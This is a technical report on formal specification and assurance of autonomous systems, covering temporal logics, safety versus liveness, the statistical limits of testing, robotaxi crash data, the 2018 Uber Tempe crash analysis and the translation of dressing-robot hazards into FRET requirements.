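# Formal specification of autonomous systems and what well-specified autonomy would require

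## What a formal specification is and what autonomy adds to the task

A formal specification states what a system must and must not do, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Computer scientists developed such languages to reason about programs, and engineers now also use them for aircraft, cars and robots. A requirement in ordinary language, such as "the robot must stop for people", leaves open how close a person has to be, how soon the robot has to stop, and what counts as stopping. Once someone has settled those questions in a formula, a computer can check a design, a simulation or a running robot against it.

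*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of an autonomous system as one that can make decisions independently of its operator. Some autonomous systems are pure software and others act in the physical world. The running example here is a delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements and through office lobbies, among people who have not agreed to look out for it.

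### The requirement and the model

Engineers use the word "specification" both for what a system ought to do and for how it works. In the 2016 paper *Specification*, Rozier, a researcher at Iowa State University, calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in assuring autonomous systems and uses a separate symbol for each meaning. The formula φ (phi) describes required behaviour, and the system model M describes how the system works. For the delivery robot, M might list the states "driving", "braking" and "stopped", the events that cause transitions between them, and the time the brakes take. The requirement that the robot stop for people belongs in φ.

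Verification then means checking whether M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. M satisfies φ when φ permits every behaviour that M allows, so a single run that violates φ shows that M does not satisfy it. A model checker, a program that automates this check, negates φ and searches for a run of M that satisfies the negation. If it finds one, the engineer gets a concrete sequence of events to replay.

The model M and the specification φ must both be right, and they must come from different sources. If someone writes φ by copying what M already does, a positive result is no evidence that M behaves as it should. A positive result also applies only to M. If the model's brakes grip better on wet tiles than the real ones do, the robot may still hit someone even though the proof is correct.

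### Statements about time

Most of what people want from a robot concerns order and timing, which temporal logic can express. Pnueli (1977) applied this logic to software in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. The classical theory of correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and halt. An operating system is supposed to keep running, so its correctness depends on how it keeps responding. Pnueli described a system by its states, the possible steps between them and a starting state, so an execution is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The paper already mentions programs for driving robots as a case the scheme covers.

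Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about such sequences with four main operators:

- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
- X p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- p U q, "until": q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it.

G ¬collision means that a collision never happens, and F delivered means that the parcel eventually arrives. G(bumper → X motor_off) requires the motor to be off one step after any touch on the bumper. The formula locked U at_address requires the parcel lid to stay locked until the robot reaches the address. It also requires the robot to get there, which is easy to overlook.

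Nesting the operators gives the response pattern G(P → F Q), which means that whenever P happens, Q eventually follows. Sogokon and colleagues describe it as a very common kind of specification. For the robot, the pattern becomes G(near → F stopped), which is nearly useless because a robot that stops an hour later still satisfies it. Pnueli deliberately set timing aside, noting that whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds is a separate, quantitative question.

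Signal temporal logic (STL) fills that gap. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, designed it for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance. Compared with LTL it has two additions. The basic statements can compare a real number with a threshold, and the temporal operators can carry a time interval. The robot's stopping rule becomes

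G(near → F[0,0.5 s] stopped)

where "near" means that a person is closer than 2 m, and "stopped" means that the speed is below some threshold close to zero. In words: at all times, if a person is closer than 2 m, the robot is at a standstill at some moment within the next half second. A simpler companion is the distance rule, G(distance > 0.5 m).

No single logic can express every requirement. LTL, for example, cannot express "It is always possible for the robot to get back to its charger", because this concerns paths the robot could take, whether or not it takes them. Sogokon and colleagues use a branching logic, computation tree logic, for a requirement of this form.

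### Safety and liveness

Temporal requirements come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property P as the set of acceptable infinite executions and ask what can be determined from a finite beginning of an execution.

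- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation could bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that puts the whole execution in P.

The distance rule is a safety property because once the distance has dropped to 0.4 m, nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. F delivered is a liveness property, since a late parcel might still arrive. Without a deadline, the stopping rule G(near → F stopped) is also a liveness property, and no finite recording can show that it was violated. Adding the half-second limit makes it a safety property, because any violation then occurs at an identifiable instant. This makes the version with the limit much better for testing a robot or monitoring it in service.

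Hillel Wayne points out in the newsletter Computer Things that a system can satisfy a specification made only of safety properties by doing nothing. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot, for example, never breaks the stopping rule. But doing nothing is not always enough for a robot among people, because a person can walk up to it while it is parked, and the distance rule then fails. That rule is not realizable, meaning that no robot could guarantee it for everything the people nearby might do.

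Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the safety half of locked U at_address is that the parcel lid never opens before the robot arrives, and the liveness half is that the robot does arrive. The split is useful because the halves need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of street corners still to pass.

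Engineers use "safety" more broadly than logicians do. Sogokon and colleagues write that a safety-critical requirement may demand such things as reaching a target state, stability and the absence of oscillations. Logicians classify reaching a target state as a liveness property.

### How well a rule holds

Besides a yes or no, STL can give a number, called robustness, for the margin by which a rule holds or fails, so near misses are visible. For a statement of the form "x is greater than c", the robustness at one moment is x − c. Negation flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. A positive result means that the rule holds, a negative one means that it fails, and zero is inconclusive (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*).

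Suppose the robot passes a pedestrian and records four distances. The distance rule has a threshold of 0.5 m:

| Reading | Distance | Distance minus 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 3 | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 1.1 m | 0.6 m |

"Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is 0.3 m. Had the third reading been 0.4 m, the robustness would have been −0.1 m and the rule would have failed. In *RTAMT*, an account of a monitoring tool from Toyota and the Austrian Institute of Technology, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) give an example in which two controllers had to keep a signal at or below 1.1. One succeeded with a robustness of +0.048, and the other failed with −0.198. Testers value such numbers because they can guide a search. A program that generates test cases can vary the pedestrian's path to push the robustness down from 0.3 m towards zero, whereas a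 bare "passed" doesn't show which changes bring the system closer to failure.

The robustness value covers only four readings, and the pedestrian may have come closer between two of them. The value is even easier to misread for rules with an "if" in them, because "if p then q" is equivalent to "not p, or q", and "or" takes the larger value. At the first reading the person is 3.0 m away, so "near" is false by a metre, and the stopping rule holds at that moment with a margin of at least 1 whether or not the robot can stop. Yamaguchi and colleagues show the same effect with a rule that a request must receive a grant within 5 time units. In one recording no request ever came, yet the ordinary robustness was +1. A variant of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs returned plus infinity, which indicates that nothing had tested the rule.

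### The right rule, or only a rule

All of this serves verification, the check that a system or a model of it meets its specification. Validation is the check that the specification expresses what people wanted. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" When a moving solar array on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter hit the spacecraft, the agency traced the collision to requirements for the array's keep-out zone that engineers had not adequately defined or checked.

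The stopping rule also has a gap. While a person stands 1 m away, it requires only that the robot be stationary at some moment within every half second. A robot that repeatedly halts for an instant and then creeps forward for 0.4 s satisfies the rule, and a model checker would correctly report that it does. The natural repair is to require the robot to stay stopped until the person has left: G(near → F[0,0.5 s](stopped U ¬near)). But "until" also requires that the person eventually leave, so the robot breaks the new rule if the person never leaves.

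People are not good at spotting such things by reading formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 adults a simple grid game of capture the flag and a set of STL constraints on one team's moves, then asked whether every plan that met the constraints would win. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have done slightly better. Participants did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed a loss, which is the worse kind of error. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. The task was simple, training was brief, and only 13 participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods, so the 45% figure should not be applied to professional teams. The result still weakens the common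 assumption that a specification is easy to validate because it is formal.

### What autonomy adds

Ordinary business software also has requirements and bugs. The difference with a robot is easiest to see in its parts, which are perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw camera and laser data into claims about the world, such as "person, 1.4 m, ahead". Planning chooses whether to carry on, go round or wait. Control turns that choice into commands for motors and brakes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of an underwater inspection vehicle that has these parts, with sensors at one end and actuators at the other.

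Meeting the stopping rule depends on all of them. If perception needs 0.2 s to recognise a person and planning needs 0.05 s to react, the brakes have 0.25 s left. A harder problem is that "near" in the formula refers to the actual distance, but the software has only an estimate from perception. A robot can brake correctly every time it detects somebody and still violate the rule if it fails to detect someone nearby. A payroll program doesn't have this problem because its rules concern figures it already holds in memory.

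The robot's environment is another source of difficulty. Rozier says autonomy requires systems that react in real time in an open environment, one whose contents no designer can list in advance. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and regards the environment as arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. There is some evidence that crude models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But those bugs had already been found, and reproducing a known failure is easier than discovering a new one. In practice, engineers instead limit the environments a system has to handle. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems work in bounded settings, within what the car industry calls an operational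 design domain: the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which a system is designed.

Autonomy also removes the person whose judgement fills the gaps in an instruction. A human courier can follow "take care around children" without a formula, but when a machine makes the choices, somebody has to write that judgement down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety requirements for systems of this kind are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. Farrell and colleagues contrast "avoid collisions with pedestrians" with "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". An engineer can turn the first into a distance and a threshold, but it is unclear what to measure for the second.

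Learned components are hard to specify for a different reason. Their behaviour comes from training on data, and they are usually neural networks. Engineers can write a planner as explicit rules that others can inspect, but they train a network to recognise people because nobody knows how to define "person" in terms of pixels. For the same reason, nobody can write the obvious φ for it. Farrell and colleagues call for new specification languages for perception that could describe a component as reliable with some probability, at least on data like its training data. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) similarly argues that whole systems need probabilistic requirements because they combine learned components, a varying environment and imperfect sensors. The stopping rule doesn't allow for probabilities, so missing one pedestrian in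 a million violates it just as missing a thousand would.

Rozier asks what the road to a future "full of well-specified (formally analyzable) critical systems" should look like. The phrase in brackets sets a minimum, which is that requirements be in a form a machine can analyse. In this report, "well-specified" also means that the requirements are checked for quality, tied to stated assumptions and used from design to operation. So far, the stopping rule meets only the minimum. Any check of its quality would have to catch the creeping robot. The rule comes with no assumptions about how fast people approach or how reliably the camera detects them, and the formula that guided the design does not yet run on the robot in the lobby.

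## The assurance that safety-critical autonomy needs and what current practice provides

Regulators in the United States and Europe expect the makers of large passenger aircraft to show that any failure capable of destroying the aircraft happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Few robots need to be that safe, but the target is a useful example because simple arithmetic shows that nobody can demonstrate it by testing alone.

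### How far testing can go

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that a system runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). That chance is about 5% when λn = 3, so if the true rate were above 3/n, a failure-free run of n hours would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three.

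3/n falls to one in a billion when n is 3 billion hours. One machine running without pause would need about 342,000 years to reach that, and 10,000 machines would need 34 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would then need 4.7 billion hours. Fixing the fault also changes the system, and it is debatable how many of the earlier hours still count.

Road traffic is an easier case because deaths are far more frequent. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car must drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average driver.

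A car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 250 million miles, and its chance of having none is 22%.

### What the robotaxi record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven that far. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 at the human rate. The difference matches Waymo's (2026) estimate of 841 prevented crashes.

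Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. These figures imply about 3 such crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers.

There is much less evidence on deaths. *Data*, a 2026 Arizona newspaper article on Waymo's crash rates, describes a collision in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Nothing in its account suggests that the Waymo car caused the crash, but Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts. There may have been others, since the article's crash data cover only the year to May 2026. Even if nobody else died in a crash involving a Waymo car over the 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be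 about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national average of 1.2, and any further death would raise it. With only one death, the observed rate would be about 0.4 per 100 million miles, so the cars may still prove less deadly than human drivers, but they haven't yet driven enough miles to establish this. Clubic likewise reports that Waymo cannot yet analyse fatal crashes separately.

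Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers never report. Even without the correction, human drivers would have roughly four times as many injury crashes as the robotaxis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the US insurers' research body, studied about 50 million of the earlier miles and found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. In Austin, however, the robotaxis' overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

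Some critics object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap mostly reflects automatic emergency braking rather than better driving software. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports this objection and a warning from the insurers' institute that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The point about braking helps explain why the cars do well, but it matters less to pedestrians, who benefit either way.

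There is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on mapped city streets. That evidence does not automatically carry over to a new city, to snow or to next month's software, because each changes something the earlier results depended on. The mileage also falls far short of the aviation target. At an average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion hours needed.

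### The case for specification, and an objection

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) discusses a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways. To check it directly, a company would have to run the unverified system on public roads long enough to collect the data, putting the public at risk. Engineers of conventional systems instead break such a target into requirements on the sensors, actuators and control system that together imply it.

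For example, suppose an aircraft can fly safely on either of two computers, and each fails at most once in 100,000 hours. Testing can support that figure with 300,000 hours without a failure per computer, which would take one test unit about 34 years but 100 units only about four months. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail in the same hour is at most 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the target.

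The argument works only if someone has stated exactly what each computer must do and has shown that the aircraft stays safe whenever at least one of them does it. The first task calls for a formal specification and the second for a proof. Unlike a test, a proof covers every behaviour the system model allows, including sequences of events so rare that no test fleet would encounter them.

But the calculation depends heavily on the computers failing independently. If both run the same software, one bug can stop both at once. Showing by testing alone that such shared failures occur less than once in a billion hours would still take 3 billion hours. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers verify requirements against models of the system and its environment, and cannot model what they don't know about. They also want research on whether the detailed requirements are correct and complete,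 since proving that the parts meet them is of little use if meeting them all doesn't achieve the original target.

This objection is right, but it hardly strengthens the case for testing alone. Many assumptions are far easier to test than an accident rate. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether the delivery robot's brakes work within 0.25 s on wet tiles. If the proof assumes that the camera misses fewer than one person in a million, then by the rule of three testers need 3 million encounters without a miss. A hundred robots that each meet 300 people a day would reach that number in 100 days, provided someone has a reliable way to notice misses. These tests will never settle other assumptions, such as how fast a stranger on a scooter might approach, but writing them down at least helps testers know where to look.

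### Practice in 2016 and in 2026

All this assumes that the requirements exist, but Rozier reported in 2016 that at NASA they often did not. Some critical systems went through design without anything a formal-methods researcher would accept as a set of requirements. Other projects formally defined their requirements only during testing, too late to influence the design. Where engineers did write requirements early, they often mixed descriptions of how the system is built, statements of how it should behave and legal arguments that it satisfies the rules, sometimes in a single sentence. No tool can check a system model M against a formula φ when one sentence contains pieces of both.

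Rozier cites estimates that 70% of faults enter a system in the early design phases, while engineers find 96.5% of faults later, during integration and testing. Removing a fault at acceptance or in operation costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it during early design. Writing the specification early also takes time. In the projects Rozier describes, people spent far longer preparing the inputs than the computer spent checking them.

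Rozier's paper is organised around four questions about specifications: where they will come from, how to measure their quality, how best to use them, and how to organise them. The workshop Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems brought together 30 participants from formal methods, robotics and industry in June 2024, and Farrell and colleagues published its report in June 2026. The workshop's list of challenges gives a fair idea of how much progress has been made on each question, although the workshop did not set out to answer them.

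**Origins.** Rozier listed six possible sources of specifications, from designers trained to write formulas to programs that extract rules from existing code. Extraction from code is automatic, but a new system has no code at the design stage, and rules taken from finished code may repeat its bugs. One of the workshop's case studies, on a robotic arm for catching space debris, shows that requirements still arrive late. The team wrote its 20 requirements when the system already existed. The work was still useful because experiments on a physical rig exposed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do.

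**Quality.** By 2016, automatic checks could find requirements that contradict each other and rules that nothing can ever trigger, but there was no agreed way to tell when a set of requirements was complete. Farrell and colleagues still ask how many tests are enough and what coverage would mean for a system that meets new situations. They add that when several methods are used together, such as one team proving something about the planner while another tests the whole robot, it can be unclear whether both teams have checked the same property.

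Rozier wanted engineers to use one specification from design through testing into operation, and gave examples of rules that work well on a flying drone. One rule is that if a sensor shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows, something is wrong with the sensor. Ten years later, Farrell and colleagues say it is still hard to build runtime monitors that are both expressive and efficient. They also see no settled way to combine proofs, simulations, tests and physical experiments into one convincing safety argument.

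A large project accumulates specifications for every subsystem at every level of detail, and Rozier found that ordinary database tables handle the relationships between them badly. Rozier's group was instead trying a graph database that links each formula to the signals it uses and the diagnoses that depend on it. In 2026, the problem is keeping requirements, safety arguments and actual behaviour aligned as the system changes. Farrell and colleagues expect that tools that work together, and languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees, are 10 to 20 years away.

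Those dates are rough judgements by people in the field. Still, it is sobering that the workshop's goals for the next ten years include standard terminology and a shared set of benchmark problems. Farrell and colleagues also observe that existing certification standards do not suit systems that adapt and learn.

Learned components have become more prominent since Rozier wrote. According to Farrell and colleagues, researchers have made progress in analysing neural networks in isolation, but they do not yet know how to turn those results into a guarantee about a whole system. The workshop's case studies offer limited help with this problem, because machine learning was not central in 8 of the 11.

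*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) describes specifying learned components as still more of a craft than a science. According to the paper, teams often specify machine-learning applications by optimisation and efficiency measures rather than by quality requirements based on the needs of the people affected. The paper presents the view of a group of British researchers after a 2021 workshop and did not survey companies, so it is weak evidence of how common this practice is.

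The habit would be a problem because an accuracy target treats every error alike. Suppose the team behind the delivery robot requires its person detector to be right on 99% of test images. A detector that fails on a random 1% of images meets that target, and so does one that fails on nearly everyone in a wheelchair, if wheelchair users appear in 1% of the images. Farrell and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. An accuracy score does not reflect this difference unless somebody has written down which mistakes matter.

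### A missing requirement in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

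| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
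| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

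The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet people at Uber knew about the hazard. The company's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, which their training had prepared them for.

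Adding a rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have been enough by itself, because it would have applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, and the software never classified her as one. A better requirement would be that when an object of any class is reclassified, the software must keep its earlier positions and use them to predict its path. Engineers could check this on a model of the tracking software in which the classification may change at any step. The check would find a violation at the first change, even if nobody had thought of a woman with a bicycle.

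The braking was a different kind of failure, because the software followed its design and the design was wrong. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Its designers had included this delay because they worried about violent reactions to false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit her at 39 mph. The software would have passed a check against its design.

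The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while streaming a television show on a phone, not either of these flaws. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference, and Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Better requirements would have added another layer of protection when the others had failed or were switched off.

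Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to account for people crossing mid-block, and to brake immediately in an emergency even if it cannot avoid a crash. In the company's simulation of the same crash, which the engineers by then knew to test, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time.

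## Writing requirements in a formal language

Uber's test operators had learned to expect people crossing mid-block, but the car's software made no allowance for them. Engineers use hazard analysis to get that kind of knowledge into a design early. They go through a task step by step and ask how each step could go wrong. For every failure that could hurt somebody, they write a requirement, first in ordinary language and then, if they want a computer to check it, as a formula.

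### From hazard to sentence

Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, analysed a two-armed robot that helps people into a jacket or a surgical gown. They drew the task as a flowchart of about 20 steps and analysed each step using SHARD, a method with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the delivery robot's step "detect a person", omission means missing somebody. Commission means reporting a person who isn't there, which could make the robot brake in front of a cyclist. Late detection leaves too little time to brake, and a wrong value might place a person 3 m away who is actually 1 m away. Early detection poses no apparent danger here, but the guide words are only prompts and need not each reveal a hazard at every step.

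The team found that SHARD dealt superficially with people, so they also used STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) for the user's errors. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. A user might lose their balance, get tangled in the garment or change their mind halfway through. The two analyses identified 146 hazards, 105 from robot errors and 41 from user errors.

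The scenario assumed that the user follows the expected sequence, and the analysis left out harm to pets or relatives who come within the robot's reach. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues also warn that an emergency stop, the usual remedy in factories, could injure someone halfway into a sleeve. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a dressing system whose developers tried to make up for such simplified scenarios by observing people dressing other people. One requirement is that the robot must safely abort the task and offer the user other help if a snag or discomfort persists. Someone has to define "persists" and "safely" before that requirement can be written as a formula.

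### Structured English

Few engineers can write temporal logic fluently, and plain English is too imprecise. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), a free program developed at Ames Research Center, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH and translates each sentence into logic.

A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* gives an example requirement for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. If something strays onto the runway during an automatic take-off, the software that combines the sensor readings must detect it at the next time step with probability above 0.99.

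| Field | What it states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode in which the requirement applies | in auto_takeoff mode |
| Condition | What triggers it | whenever incursion |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | SensorSelection |
| Shall | That the sentence is a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | with probability > 0.99 |
| Timing | When the response must hold | at the next timepoint |
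| Response | What must be true | satisfy incursionDetected |

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. The choices for the other fields give 560 combinations. FRET's developers generated a formula for each combination in advance, so the tool only has to look up the right one and fill in the names. When they tested these formulas on randomly generated models, they found that, for requirements that apply within a mode, an early version imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. The developers are experienced logicians and had missed this mistake, which is a good argument for testing a set of templates once instead of writing every formula by hand.

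FRETISH is easy to read, but its keywords have exact meanings that a newcomer may not guess. The delivery robot's stopping rule is "Whenever near Robot shall within 0.5 seconds satisfy stopped", which permits the robot to creep forward between halts. Replacing "whenever" with "upon" weakens the rule further, because "upon" triggers the response only at the moment "near" becomes true. The robot could then halt once and drive on while the person is still there. Replacing "within 0.5 seconds" with "after 0.5 seconds" would be worse, because "after" means that the response must not hold during the first half second, so the robot would break the rule by stopping early.

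If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually". Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues' survey of four projects, *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), includes a requirement that an aircraft engine controller must meet its control objectives when sensors are faulty and it is following the pilot's commands. The FRETISH version has no timing, so taken alone it sets no deadline.

Some requirements cannot be expressed in FRETISH. FRET's developers could express 313 of the 370 probabilistic requirements they collected from publications and public repositories. Most of the others needed constructions that FRETISH lacks, such as a time window that starts in the future ("between 0.5 and 2 time units from now"). FRETISH also has no way to write "for every sensor", so the engine team used a naming convention instead.

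### 146 requirements for a dressing robot

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Manchester, is the fullest recent account of the whole process of turning hazards into formulas. The team started with 146 English requirements that three of its members, working with other researchers, had earlier derived from the dressing robot's hazards. An expert on the robot reviewed all the requirements and explained their background. Two researchers then wrote the FRETISH versions, and the robot expert and a FRET expert checked every one. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours discussing unclear requirements with the robot expert.

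Requirement R103 went through three forms:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| English, paraphrased | Whenever something needs correcting, the robot must correct it in a timely manner. |
| FRETISH | Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied |
| Logic, with shortened names | G((¬required ∧ X required) → X F[0,30] applied) ∧ (required → F[0,30] applied) |

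The first half of the formula applies when "required" changes from false to true. The robot then has 30 seconds to act, counted from the next step, where the change takes effect. The second half applies when correction is already required at the start, so there is no change to detect. Somebody writing the formula by hand could easily forget the second half.

The 30 seconds came from the robot expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. In another requirement, "timely" became 5 ticks, where a tick is one step of the model. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers are precise but not obviously right. A probability of 0.9 lets the robot miss one potential collision in ten, and 30 seconds is a long time if the correction is to release a pinched arm. Chakraborty and colleagues don't claim that the numbers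 are final, and they point out that FRET can expose an ambiguity but can't settle it. Still, a nurse or physiotherapist who would have accepted "timely" can now object to "30 seconds".

Many deadlines remain open even in the formal version. Of the final requirements, 44 use "immediately" and only 10 use "within" a stated time. "Immediately" means at the same step of the model as the trigger. For example, the robot must stop moving immediately when it loses track of the user. No physical arm stops in zero time, so somebody still has to decide how many milliseconds a step may represent. The formula also does not address the warning about emergency stops, since an arm that freezes while pulling on a sleeve satisfies it just as well as one that freezes in mid-air.

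The researchers split and merged the 146 requirements into 117 distinct formal ones. They divided requirement S17, about a user who gets in the robot's way, into three because it combined several duties. One of the three, to pause and remind the user to keep still, was identical to S11, which came from a different stage of the task. The researchers kept both records so that anyone who later changes the formula can see every hazard it guards against.

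Merging requirements can also lose part of their meaning. One English requirement was that the robot listen for the user's voice while speaking, and another was that it stop speaking when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which requires the robot to stop its audio once it has detected speech but doesn't require it to listen. A robot with its microphone switched off satisfies this formula because it never detects speech.

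FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realizable. Chakraborty and colleagues ran this check separately on six categories of requirements, such as safety and communication, and found two kinds of problems.

The more common problem was missing starting conditions. In four of the categories, the checker found groups of requirements that could fail at the first step. The team concluded that the requirements did not describe the robot's starting state in enough detail, and left the fix for later.

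The other problem was a real conflict. One rule required the robot to confirm any ambiguous or risky command immediately. When speech was incomplete or the room was noisy, two other rules required it to use more than one channel of communication, such as speech and a screen, before confirming. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot can't confirm it immediately and also use more than one channel first. The proposed repair requires the robot to use more than one channel before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. The team repeated the check but does not report the outcome. The repair also has a weakness. A "before" rule holds if the later event never happens, so a robot that never confirms anything would satisfy the new rule, though not the old one.

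The checker timed out on two groups of safety requirements and crashed on a third. It also timed out on several groups in the category that covers the robot's capabilities and the user's authority. It is not yet known whether the requirements within each of these groups are compatible. Because the checker ran on each category separately, it could also have missed a clash between a safety rule and a communication rule. It does not account for probabilities.

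### What the writing costs

Most of the human effort goes into finding out what people mean. When researchers formalised the engine controller's requirements with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, 14 English requirements grew into 42. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), much of the added detail came from conversations and was not in any document. The 21 requirements of the self-flying aircraft took about 30 hours of discussion, or nearly an hour and a half each. The dressing study's ten hours average only four minutes per requirement, but they exclude the two researchers' own work over the ten weeks.

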